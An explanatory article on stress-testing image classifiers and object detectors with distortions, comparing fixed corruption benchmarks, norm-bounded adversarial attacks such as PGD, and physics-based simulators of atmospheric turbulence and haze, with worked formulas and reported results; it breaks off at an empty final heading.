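# Learned generators of physically plausible image distortions for stress-testing vision systems

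## Stress-testing a vision system with distorted images

A vision system is a computer program that identifies what is in an image. A classifier names the main object, while a detector draws a labelled box around each object it recognises. Nearly all such systems today are neural networks trained on large collections of photographs. Cameras in the field often produce worse images than these because of fog, rain, hot air or bad lenses, and accuracy can fall a long way as a result. Stress-testing means distorting images on purpose to find out where a system fails before anyone relies on it. The distortions can come from simple formulas, from a simulation of the physics, or from a learned generator, which is a second neural network trained on examples to turn clean images into distorted ones.

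### A car on a hot road

The University of Bristol distributes a short video of a car driving towards the camera on a desert road. *Deep Learning Techniques for Atmospheric Turbulence Removal* (Hill, Anantrasirichai and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was filmed with a 400 mm lens at a distance of about 500 metres, in air at 46°C. Air that hot is turbulent, which makes straight lines look wavy and smears fine detail. If a security firm wanted to run a car detector on such a camera, how could a tester find the images on which the detector will miss the car?

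One way to get distorted images is to film them outdoors. *Long-range Turbulence Mitigation* (2024) describes a collection of 1,500 real videos, shot with a telephoto camera at distances of 1 to 13 km. But such footage usually has no undistorted version for comparison. When the detector misses a car, the tester can't easily tell whether the turbulence caused the miss or the car was simply too small. The tester also can't choose which distortion the air produces. Indoor set-ups with gas hobs or heat chambers provide a clean reference, but Hill and colleagues point out that with gas hobs the light crosses only a very short stretch of hot air.

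Testers mostly start with clean images whose content they know, then distort them. This can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. Hill, Achim and colleagues (2025), in *DMAT*, ran a turbulence simulator over photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They measured mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that rewards finding the objects, placing the boxes tightly and raising few false alarms. A detector named LW-DETR fell from 0.628 to 0.192, and from 0.566 to 0.164 on a subset with only cars and people. The largest YOLO11 model, from a family that many real-time applications use, fell from 0.576 to 0.101. Hill, Liu and Anantrasirichai (2025), in *MAMAT*, used the same simulator and photo collection, but the larger of their two YOLOv11 models fell less, from 0.591 to 0.258. The two tests selected their images differently and may have set the simulator differently,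 so neither result can be taken as YOLO's general accuracy in turbulence.

How much turbulence degrades detection depends on the detector as well as the strength of the turbulence. In *Impact of Atmospheric Turbulence and Pointing Error on Earth Observation* (2026), even very weak turbulence clearly degraded ship detection by YOLOv8 but barely affected RetinaNet, whose recall (the share of real ships it finds) fell from 77.08% to 76.79%. RetinaNet had lower recall than YOLOv8 without turbulence, so this stability alone does not make it the better choice.

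### How air, water and glass change an image

Lens blur is the simplest case. A perfect lens would focus each point of the scene onto one point of the sensor; a real one spreads it into a small patch, the point spread function. Write J for the clean image, I for the recorded one, and p and q for positions in the image. Then

I(p) = Σ k(p, q) · J(q), summed over all q,

where k(p, q) is the share of the light from q that lands on p. If the lens is merely out of focus, k depends (to a good approximation) only on the offset between p and q, so every point spreads into the same patch.

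In atmospheric turbulence, pockets of warm and cool air bend light by slightly different amounts. Each point of the scene is shifted and blurred a little, by amounts that vary across the image and from moment to moment. *Computational Imaging through Atmospheric Turbulence* (Chan and Chimitt, 2023) includes photographs of a text board about 500 metres away in which some words are blurred and others are legible. Chan and Chimitt identify distance and heat as the main causes. The effects build up along the path of the light, so they aren't noticeable across a room.

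Haze and fog mostly leave the geometry alone and take away contrast. The standard model is

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd),

applied at every pixel. J is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air and I the brightness the camera records. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the haze itself. The transmission t is the fraction of the light from the object that gets through to the camera, d is the distance to the object, and β is the scattering coefficient, which sets how thick the haze is. Two points at the same distance with clean brightnesses J₁ and J₂ differ in the hazy image by t(J₁ − J₂), so haze multiplies contrast by t. Take β = 0.02 per metre, the thickest setting in a well-known set of artificially fogged street scenes. A car 50 metres away keeps about 37% of its contrast, and a car 150 metres away about 5%.

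The formula requires a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph doesn't contain. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to estimate relative depth, rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1, and varied β from 0.4 to 3.6. They warn that β values are not comparable between studies because they depend on how each study measures depth. In their tests, fog mainly made detectors miss small drones; false alarms rose much less. On one video, a tracker built on the smallest detector had a perfect tracking score of 1.000 in clear air, 0.265 at β = 1.6 and zero at β = 3.6. When half of the detector's training images contained fog, the tracker scored 0.988 at β = 1.6 and 0.566 at β = 3.6.

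Rain combines several effects. Falling drops leave bright streaks while the shutter is open, distant drops blend together and look much like haze, and drops on the lens bend and blur whatever is behind them.

### The set of images on which the answer should stay the same

A tester looking for failures needs a rule for which distorted images count. From here on, let x be a whole clean image and y the correct answer for it. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) informally defines the perturbation set S(x) as the images that count as equivalent to x, so a system should give the same answer on all of them. The set includes a car behind thin haze, but not a car behind haze so thick that no human could find it, because a detector that reports an empty road there has made no real mistake.

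Testing then becomes a search problem. For a model f, find the image x′ that achieves

maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x),

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The usual procedure starts from some image in the set and computes the gradient, which is the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. It takes a small step that way, moves back inside the set if the step has left it, and repeats. A high loss is not yet an error, so at the end the tester checks whether the answer has actually changed.

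The failure rate found by a search for distortions that cause errors can depend heavily on the choice of S(x). *AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) searched over A and β in the formula above for haze that would make four image classifiers go wrong. With a single A and a single β for the whole picture, the misclassification rate on ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) was between 3% and 9%. When both could vary smoothly across the picture, it was between 96% and nearly 100%. Both runs used the same classifiers, photographs and formula, so the difference came from which haze was allowed.

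### Worst case and average case

A search of this kind is worst-case testing. The alternative is to draw distortions at random and count errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two side by side. For a collection C of corruptions, each with its real-world frequency, average-case robustness is the expected accuracy

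E over c ~ C of P( f(c(x)) = y ),

while worst-case robustness is the lowest accuracy that any small change δ can bring about:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y ).

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and b is a small budget. (Read literally, this picks one δ for all images. Attacks in practice usually pick a fresh one for each image, as the search above does.)

A vision system can do well on random distortions and still fail a test that searches for harmful ones. Suppose one distortion in a thousand makes the detector miss the car. Its average accuracy is 99.9%, and a tester who tries a hundred random distortions will see no failure about nine times in ten. A search might find a failure in a few steps.

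Whether to measure average or worst-case performance depends partly on where the distortion comes from. An attacker who can edit the image file will pick the worst change available, so average performance is a poor guide to the damage. Other attackers alter the scene or the camera, for example by putting graffiti on a traffic sign or a barely noticeable film over the lens. Natural distortions, such as those caused by hot air, do not respond to the detector, so the average seems to be the proper measure for them if their frequencies are known, which they usually are not. Worst-case search is also useful for natural distortions. An intruder can wait for a foggy morning, and a camera that runs day and night will eventually meet rare conditions anyway. Searching is an easy way to learn what those conditions might be.

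### Networks that generate distortions

Generative models learn to produce new images that resemble their training examples. The four kinds relevant here differ in the data they need and in how easily a tester can control them.

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) learns from pairs of images that show the same scene clean and distorted. An encoder network compresses the difference between the two images into a latent code z, a short vector of numbers, and a decoder network rebuilds the distorted image from the clean one and z. Training also keeps the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution. After training, the tester can discard the encoder, pick a new z, and use the decoder to apply a new distortion to any clean image. Wong and Kolter build their perturbation sets this way, and a stress test can search for distortions by adjusting z.

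In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each network trains on the other's mistakes, so nobody has to specify what fog looks like. A known weakness, which is serious for testers who want variety, is that the generator may end up producing only a few outputs that the discriminator classifies as real.

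CycleGAN learns from unpaired images, such as a folder of clear streets and a folder of foggy ones. It trains one generator to add fog and another to remove it, and penalizes them when an image passed through both differs from the original. In its basic form, CycleGAN makes one foggy version of each photograph and offers no control over the fog's thickness. Gao and colleagues rejected image-translation networks, including CycleGAN, for their own attack because the tester can hardly adjust the haze during a search.

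A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that its developers have added to images in varying amounts. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps. A text prompt or an existing photograph can guide the result. The images are often very realistic, but each one requires many passes through the network, so long searches take a lot of computation.

### The fixed list

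The baseline is a fixed set of programmed distortions, with no search or learning. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs for fifteen common corruptions, including camera noise, defocus, motion blur, snow, frost, fog and JPEG compression, and applied each at five severities to the ImageNet validation photographs. The resulting test set, ImageNet-C, has 75 distortions. A classifier's score on each corruption is its total error over the five severities as a percentage of that of AlexNet, an older network, and its overall score is the average over all fifteen. AlexNet therefore scores 100, while ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate classifier, scored 76.7. On a second measure, which counts only the errors that corruption adds to those on clean images, Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change from AlexNet to the ResNets.

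A fixed list of distortions is easy to run and repeatable, and everyone who uses it measures the same thing. However, its distortions are only modestly realistic. The fog is a random cloud texture that ignores distance, and rain is not among the fifteen distortions. The list is also dated. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that models now train on so many web images that blur, noise and compression are already in their training data, so a good score may reflect familiarity more than robustness. Their replacement uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as mosaics of small pictures and pasted stickers. These make the test harder, but probably less useful to someone who owns a camera beside a hot road.

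### Three approaches and what divides them

Testers who want to search beyond a list have three main ways to specify S(x). For a norm-bounded attack, S(x) contains every image whose pixels differ from x by less than a fixed amount in a chosen norm. For a physics-based simulator, it contains the images that result from allowed values of physical quantities such as distance, aperture and air turbulence. For a learned generator g, it contains the images g(z, x) for latent codes z in a limited region.

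People who work with learned generators and people who distrust them disagree about three things:

1. Are the generated distortions physically correct, and does the original answer still hold? Looking realistic is a weaker property than physical plausibility, which requires that some real arrangement of scene, air and camera could have produced the image. Even a plausible image is a bad test if the car has vanished from it.
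2. Do generators expose failures that nobody had thought to list? They learn from examples that somebody chose to collect.
3. When a detector misses the car in a generated image, will it also miss a real car, through real air, on the real road?

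## The case for norm-bounded attacks

A norm-bounded attack requires less knowledge of the world than a simulator or a learned generator. The tester only has to choose how to measure a change to the image and how large that change may be, and doesn't need a depth map, a model of the air or training photographs of fog.

### Balls around an image

To a computer, a colour photograph is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, which we can scale so that 0 is black and 1 is white. An image from CIFAR-10, a popular collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. If δ is the list of changes, the two most common measures of its size are

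‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, and ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

The l∞ ball of radius ε around x contains every image x + δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so no pixel value may change by more than ε. The l2 ball limits ‖δ‖₂ instead. In both cases, the altered pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so researchers write l∞ limits as fractions of 255. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset. A widely used l2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A tester can reach that limit by changing one of an image's 3,072 numbers by half the range, or by changing all of them by about 2/255 each.

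### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search a ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both testing and training. It applies the gradient search described earlier to a ball, and in spite of its name it climbs towards a higher loss. For an l∞ ball it works like this:

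1. Start from a random image in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Raise each number by a small step α if that increases the loss, and lower it by α if not.
4. Project the result back into the ball. Any number more than ε from its original value returns to the limit, and any number below 0 or above 1 returns to that range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often 10 to 100 times. Then restart from other random images and keep the worst result.

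In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ℓ(f(xₜ), y)) ),

where Π is the projection. Take a number whose original level is 100 out of 255, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2. If the random start puts it at 103, three upward steps take it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108.

The step uses the gradient's sign because the loss is approximately linear for small changes. If gᵢ is the gradient for input value i, a small change δ raises the loss by about Σ gᵢδᵢ. When no δᵢ may exceed α in size, this sum is largest if δᵢ is α for positive gᵢ and −α for negative gᵢ, which raises the loss by about α·Σ|gᵢ|. Each term may be tiny, but there are thousands of them, so a change nobody can see may still flip the answer. For an l2 ball, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer than that.

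Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the norm ball around each of a few test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. This is good evidence that PGD comes close to finding the worst image in the ball, though an isolated worse one could still exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

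### What the defenders value

Mądry and colleagues wanted to say exactly what a model should resist. Earlier defences often stopped particular known attacks and left open what would happen with the next one. With a ball, anyone can check whether an altered image counts by subtracting the original. The definition also gives a training goal. Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that solve

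minimise E[ maximise ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) over x′ in S(x) ] over θ,

so the network learns from the worst images that an attack can find during training. If the loss is small over the whole ball, no allowed attack can succeed. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks, which was a great improvement in 2017.

Exact definitions also make results comparable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by accuracy within fixed balls, and researchers can download many of the models. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tests three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers from earlier work, starting with the same 10,000 test images for each. It reports that the models classified 8,706, 8,174 and 9,006 of these images correctly before any attack. Another laboratory can repeat such a test exactly, which is hard to do with footage of hot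 air. A shared measure also makes a lack of progress visible. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, report that progress on RobustBench has plateaued in recent years, well short of perfect accuracy.

The third advantage is that an image's original label nearly always stays correct. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the range from black to white, and a car is still easy to recognize after a change that small. Testers therefore don't need people to recheck the labels on thousands of images.

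Finally, robustness within a ball can sometimes be proved. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, set out the theorem behind randomized smoothing. This method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the top answer has probability at least p₁ and every other answer at most p₂. Then no change with l2 size below

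R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.32. The tester has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. But it covers every attack within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

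### Haze and a one-pixel shift

How much bad weather fits in such a ball? Take a dark surface with clean brightness J = 0.2, in haze whose own brightness is A = 0.9, at a distance where βd = 1. The haze formula gives t = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 and

I = 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.63 ≈ 0.64.

The brightness has risen by about 0.44 (113/255), which is about 14 times the common limit of 8/255. But the surface keeps 37% of its contrast, so a car with this paint would still be easy to see.

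Haze stays within the 8/255 bound only if βd is less than about 0.046, because it changes the pixel value by (A − J)(1 − t), which is 0.7 × (1 − t) here. In the thick haze from earlier, with β = 0.02 per metre, the car would have to be within 2.3 metres of the camera.

Turbulence is no easier to fit within a norm bound, because it moves parts of the image. Hardly anyone would notice a one-pixel sideways shift, but it can change a pixel next to a sharp black-white edge from 0 to 1, the largest change possible. On a 32 × 32 color image with one such vertical edge, the shift changes 96 values (32 rows × 3 channels) by 1, so its l2 size is √96 ≈ 9.8, almost twenty times the usual limit.

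Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured the l2 size of all fifteen common corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, only the mildest defocus blur, at 0.43, has an average size below 0.5. Fog ranges from 2.81 to 10.20. Certified radii also fall short of these sizes. Even with p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, certifying a radius of 2.81 by smoothing would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

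The size of a distortion is also a poor guide to how much it harms a classifier's performance. Averaged over the five severities, brightening changes an image almost twice as much as Gaussian noise does. But a classifier with standard training scored 93.3% on the brightened images and 47.1% on the noisy ones.

### Why a bigger ball does not help

Raising the limit until haze fits would also allow an edit that removes the car, because the limit applies to every pattern of change. Suppose the dark car stands on a road of brightness 0.5. A limit of 113/255 lets an attacker repaint every pixel of the car in the colour of the road, and a detector would then be right to report an empty road. At a limit of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same flat grey picture, since no brightness is more than 0.5 from mid-grey. A classifier gives that picture a single answer, which cannot match the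 original answers for images of different classes.

Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a rose hip, which they altered in four ways. Three of the changes (Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change of colour saturation) are harmless, but the fourth turns the picture into an image of another class. All four have an l∞ size of 240/255, so any l∞ limit that excludes the fourth also excludes the three harmless ones.

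Their alternative measures direction as well as size. For an image x, they call a direction u unsafe if moving far enough that way changes the true class, and they define the threat of a change δ as

the largest value of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) over all unsafe u.

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the image along u, and g(x, u) is how far the image can move along u before its class changes. Nobody knows the unsafe directions exactly, so the method estimates them from training images of other classes. Strong blur, noise and compression count as small threats, and existing attacks can search the set of small-threat distortions. This deals with much of the labelling problem, but a small threat does not show that real air could have produced the image.

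### Does training on small changes help with weather?

A norm-bounded method might still help with weather indirectly, if models trained against small changes also coped better with large natural ones. Early results conflicted. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued that errors under attack and errors on noisy images come from the same weakness, so fixing one should help with the other. But *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported that l∞ training could make models much worse on common corruptions, especially fog and loss of contrast.

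Kireev and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the perturbation radius, since earlier comparisons had mostly used existing robust models without tuning it. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 classifier averaged 74.6% accuracy with standard training, 82.7% with l∞ training at a radius of 1/255, and 73.8% at the usual 8/255. Training with an l2 radius of 0.1 did best, at 83.4%. These averages hide large differences between corruptions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of their models.

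| Corruption | Standard training | l2 radius 0.1 | l2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 83.4 | 83.8 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Motion blur | 79.1 | 82.3 | 80.0 |
| Elastic warping | 84.4 | 86.9 | 82.4 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 77.5 | 61.5 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 63.5 | 50.5 |
| Average of all fifteen | 74.6 | 83.4 | 79.4 |

Performance on fog and contrast got worse even at a radius of 0.01, the smallest tested. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, and fog makes the object itself faint. Performance on warping, the listed distortion most like turbulence, improved slightly at the small radius but fell below that of standard training at the larger one.

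The gain nearly vanished on larger photographs. On a hundred ImageNet classes, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with l∞ training and to 48.4% with l2 training. AugMix, which combines ordinary image edits during training and uses no attack, reached 52.3%.

Later work has not settled the matter. In *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023), standard PGD training lowered a ResNet-50's average accuracy on common corruptions by 6.3 percentage points, and the model again performed worst on fog. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) introduced a training method that beat plain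 adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C by only 0.57%. All the models in that comparison were adversarially trained, so it doesn't measure the gain over ordinary training.

The most favourable recent result comes from medicine. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers on five sets of small medical images, with an l∞ limit of 4/255 on the perturbations. Class-averaged accuracy rose from 24.89% to 45.78% on artificially corrupted tissue slides and from 27.72% to 60.90% on corrupted retinal scans. Of the five sets, only the pneumonia X-rays showed no improvement. Accuracy on clean images fell from 88.55% to 76.08% for the slides and from 82.90% to 72.60% for the scans. Mouton and colleagues think that ordinary networks rely on patterns that predict the class well but are easily destroyed by small changes,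 and that adversarial training discourages this. They caution that they did not test natural shifts, such as images from another hospital, or try training on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap.

Norm-bounded training can help a great deal with noise and compression if the radius suits the data. The evidence on fog is mostly unfavorable. These experiments also used classifiers much smaller than today's largest vision models, and none tested a detector on real weather.

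### Security and reliability

A defender of norm-bounded tests can argue that they are meant to measure security, not reliability in bad weather. Mądry and colleagues wrote about security and called for broader notions of similarity than the l∞ ball. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise describes PGD as a security benchmark and treats robustness to natural shifts as a separate requirement. Ordinary networks are almost defenceless against someone who can edit the image file. When Mouton and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of strong attacks, at 4/255, their ordinarily trained models scored at most 0.04%, while their adversarially trained models scored between 57% and 74%.

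This reply seems right, but it supports a narrower claim than "the model is secure". A successful attack inside the norm ball proves that the model has a weakness. But passing the test rules out only attacks inside the ball, and a real attacker doesn't have to keep changes within 8/255 or edit the image file at all.

Ford and colleagues considered resistance to attack and reliability to be related aims, and they recommended that anyone proposing a defence also test it on ImageNet-C. The results for individual corruptions suggest that they were right about noise, where the two improved together. In fog, however, the models that Kireev and colleagues trained against larger attacks were less reliable.

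## The case for simulating distortions from physics

A physics-based simulator models the air and the camera instead of changing pixels directly, so its distortions aren't limited to the small changes a norm ball allows. Atmospheric turbulence is a good example because its theory is old and detailed. Physicists can predict how much the air along a 2 km path will disturb light on average, even though they can't predict the air's exact state.

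### The strength of turbulence

The refractive index of air measures how much the air slows light, and it depends mainly on density. Warm air is thinner than cool air, so the index varies from place to place wherever the two mix. In Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence, which dates from the 1940s, the average squared difference in index between two points a distance r apart is

Dₙ(r) = Cn² · r^(2/3).

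The structure constant Cn² sets the strength of the turbulence and has the unit m^(−2/3). The law holds only for separations between the sizes of the smallest and largest eddies. Chan and Chimitt give a typical range for cameras near the ground, from 10⁻¹⁷ in weak turbulence to 10⁻¹³ in strong turbulence. One standard altitude profile they reproduce has about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ at ground level and 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ at 100 metres. At Cn² = 10⁻¹⁴, the refractive index at two points 10 cm apart typically differs by only about 5 parts in 100 million.

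Over a long path, these differences add up. Light from one point of the scene reaches different parts of the lens through slightly different air, so some of it arrives late. Physicists measure the delay as a phase, with 2π radians for one full wavelength. The lens can focus the light to a sharp point only if the delays match across its whole width. For light spreading out from a point (a spherical wave), Chan and Chimitt give the average squared phase difference between two places on the lens a distance r apart as

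D_φ(r) = 2.91 k² r^(5/3) ∫ Cn²(z) · ((L − z)/L)^(5/3) dz, from z = 0 to L.

Here k is 2π divided by the wavelength λ, L is the length of the path, and z is the distance from the camera. The factor (L − z)/L is largest at the camera, so air near the lens has the most effect. If Cn² is the same everywhere, the half of the path nearer the camera contributes 84% of the total. A hot roof just below the camera therefore distorts the image more than an equally hot road below the car.

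### The Fried parameter

When Cn² is constant, the integral equals (3/8) · Cn² · L, which gives

D_φ(r) = 1.09 k² Cn² L r^(5/3).

The Fried parameter r0, which David Fried proposed, condenses all of this into a single length. By convention, r0 is the length for which the same quantity equals 6.88 (r/r0)^(5/3). Solving for it gives

r0 = ( 6.88 / (1.09 k² Cn² L) )^(3/5).

A long exposure through turbulence shows at most about as much detail as a lens of diameter r0 would show in still air, however large the real lens is. The ratio D/r0, where D is the diameter of the camera's aperture, therefore indicates how much detail a particular camera loses to turbulence.

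This example uses green light with a wavelength of 0.5 µm, a path of 2 km and a 20 cm aperture, so k² is about 1.58 × 10¹⁴ per square metre. At Cn² = 10⁻¹⁵, k²Cn²L is 316 and r0 is about 9.6 cm. Turbulence ten times as strong divides r0 by about four. The last column gives the approximate size of the smallest detail the camera can resolve on the target, which is λL/r0, or λL/D in still air.

| Cn² (m^(−2/3)) | r0 | D/r0 | Smallest detail at 2 km |
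|---|---|---|---|
| Still air | – | – | 0.5 cm |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.6 cm | 2.1 | 1 cm |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.4 cm | 8.3 | 4 cm |

A blur of 4 cm would make a number plate unreadable but leave the outline of a car visible. The formula for long-exposure blur in *Continuous Exposure-Time Modeling for Realistic Atmospheric Turbulence Synthesis* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two values of r0. On the scale used in *D2Turb* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), turbulence is weak when D/r0 is below 2.25 and strong when it is above 3.75, so one of the two cases is weak and the other is strong.

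### Following the wave through the air

The most faithful simulators follow the light step by step. They model the air as a series of phase screens, which are thin sheets that delay the light by random amounts, with statistics taken from Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence. *Single Frame Atmospheric Turbulence Mitigation* (Mao, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. The program computes how the wave spreads on its way to the first screen, adds that screen's delays, and repeats these two steps for each screen until the wave reaches the camera. The lens then focuses the distorted wave into a point spread function. Because the air differs from one line of sight to another, the program has to repeat the whole calculation for points all over the scene.

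Simulating distortions from physics is slow. Zeng and colleagues note that accurate results typically require hundreds of screens, and they report a time of 119.63 seconds for one 256 × 256 pixel frame. At that speed, a single computer would need more than seven years to produce the 2,005,835 frames in their training set.

### Sampling the distortion directly

A faster method skips the journey and draws the phase pattern at the lens at random. It builds the pattern from Zernike polynomials, a standard set of shapes on a disc:

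φ = Σ αᵢ Zᵢ.

The first shape is a constant delay, which doesn't affect the image. The second and third are slopes across the lens that shift the image sideways or up and down, which is called tilt. The higher shapes blur the image. The coefficients αᵢ follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and theory gives their variances and correlations for any D/r0. In the example above, the variances are ten times as large under the stronger turbulence, so typical shifts are about 3.2 times as large.

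Neighbouring points of the scene send their light through nearly the same air, so their coefficients must be nearly the same too. If the program drew them independently for each pixel, a straight edge would break up into scattered dots instead of bending gently. The simulator that Zhang, Chimitt and colleagues (2024), in *Spatio-Temporal Turbulence Mitigation*, used to build a training collection called ATSyn works as follows:

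1. Draw 36 Zernike coefficients for every pixel, with the correct correlations between neighbours.
2. Shift the pixels according to the second and third coefficients.
3. Convert the higher coefficients into a blur kernel (a point spread function) for each pixel.
4. Apply the kernels to the shifted image and add camera noise.

The physics behind step 3 is the formula

h = |F(e^(−jφ))|²,

where h is the kernel, j is the imaginary unit and F is the two-dimensional Fourier transform over the aperture. Kernels of this kind are irregular. Chan and Chimitt warn against replacing them with a Gaussian, the smooth round blur of most photo editors, because real turbulence kernels aren't even symmetric. Many earlier simulators for computer vision did exactly that: they moved pixels about at random and then applied the same Gaussian blur everywhere. Mao and colleagues accept this shortcut for close-up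 pictures of faces, where the field of view is narrow, but argue that it fails for wider scenes, in which one part may be sharp while another is badly smeared.

The shift comes before the blur because each blur kernel belongs to a point in the scene, not to the pixel that receives its light. Blurring first and shifting afterwards would also bend the blurred patches. Mao and colleagues regard separating the two steps, even in this order, as a mathematical convenience, since in reality a single phase pattern causes both effects.

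In a video test, the distortion must also be consistent from one frame to the next. Zeng and colleagues treat the turbulence as a frozen pattern that drifts with the wind. In time t, the pattern moves by f·v·t/L on the sensor, where f is the focal length, v the wind speed and L the distance to the target. With a 400 mm lens, a target at 500 metres, a 5 m/s wind and 25 frames per second, the pattern moves 0.16 mm between frames, or about 32 pixels if each pixel is a typical 5 µm wide. A program that generated new turbulence for every frame would make the picture jump about in a way that no real camera records, so it would not be a fair test of a tracker.

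### The phase-to-space transform

Converting phases into kernels is the slow part of the Zernike method. An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 of them, and each needs its own Fourier transform. In 2021, Mao, Chimitt and Chan introduced the phase-to-space transform to avoid this work. It approximates every kernel as a weighted sum of a fixed set of basic kernels, and a small neural network computes the weights directly from the Zernike coefficients. Zhang and colleagues use 100 basic kernels b₁ to b₁₀₀. If J′ is the clean image after the shifts and wₖ is the map of weights for kernel k, the distorted image is

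I = Σ bₖ ∗ (wₖ · J′) + noise, summed over k = 1 to 100,

where ∗ means blurring the whole image with one kernel. So 100 ordinary blurs do the work of 65,536 separate kernels.

Feng, Xie and Metzler (2022), in *TurbuGAN*, put the transform's speedup over earlier physics-based models at 300 to 1,000 times, but the figure depends on which model it is compared with. In timings that Zeng and colleagues took from the original paper, a frame took 119.63 seconds with wave propagation, 5.88 seconds with an earlier Zernike simulator and 0.35 seconds with the transform. The transform was about 340 times as fast as wave propagation but only 17 times as fast as the Zernike simulator.

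The network only imitates a calculation of turbulence, and the formula for h gives the correct answer. Its developers can therefore create as many training examples as they like and measure its error on each one. A network that learns fog from photographs has no calculated answers to check against.

### Fitting a simulator to real footage

A tester with a camera beside a hot road may not know the strength of the turbulence there (Cn²). *TurbuGAN* offers a way to estimate it from the footage, although its main purpose is to recover a clean picture of the scene. Despite its name, its generator produces the clean scene, and a physical simulator adds the turbulence.

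The method starts with many distorted frames of one unmoving object and an initial guess at D/r0. The generator produces a clean image, and a simulator built on the phase-to-space transform distorts it many times at random. A discriminator then compares the simulated and real frames as two sets, not pair by pair, because the turbulence in any particular real frame is unknown. The method uses the result to correct the clean image and, if the user wishes, D/r0. D/r0 can be corrected this way because every step of the simulator is differentiable. The process repeats until the discriminator can't distinguish simulated frames from real ones.

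Feng and colleagues prove that if the simulated and real frames have the same distribution, the proposed scene has the right amount of detail (the correct Fourier magnitudes) at every scale the blur lets through, though not necessarily in the right places. The proof assumes that the blur is the same across the image, that its distribution is known, and that there is no noise. Real turbulence breaks all three assumptions. When the turbulence strength is also unknown, a slightly soft scene in weak turbulence could look much like a sharp scene in stronger turbulence. A tester could presumably reduce that problem by filming a printed board whose clean appearance is known.

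Feng and colleagues tested the method on both real captures and simulated frames, but they produced the simulated frames with the same phase-to-space transform that the method uses internally. Those simulated tests therefore can't reveal errors in the simulator. The method is also slow, taking around three hours for a 128 × 128 image from 2,000 frames, and it doesn't work on complex moving scenes. These limits may be acceptable if the method is only used to set one number for a fixed camera.

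### Why physical parameters are useful

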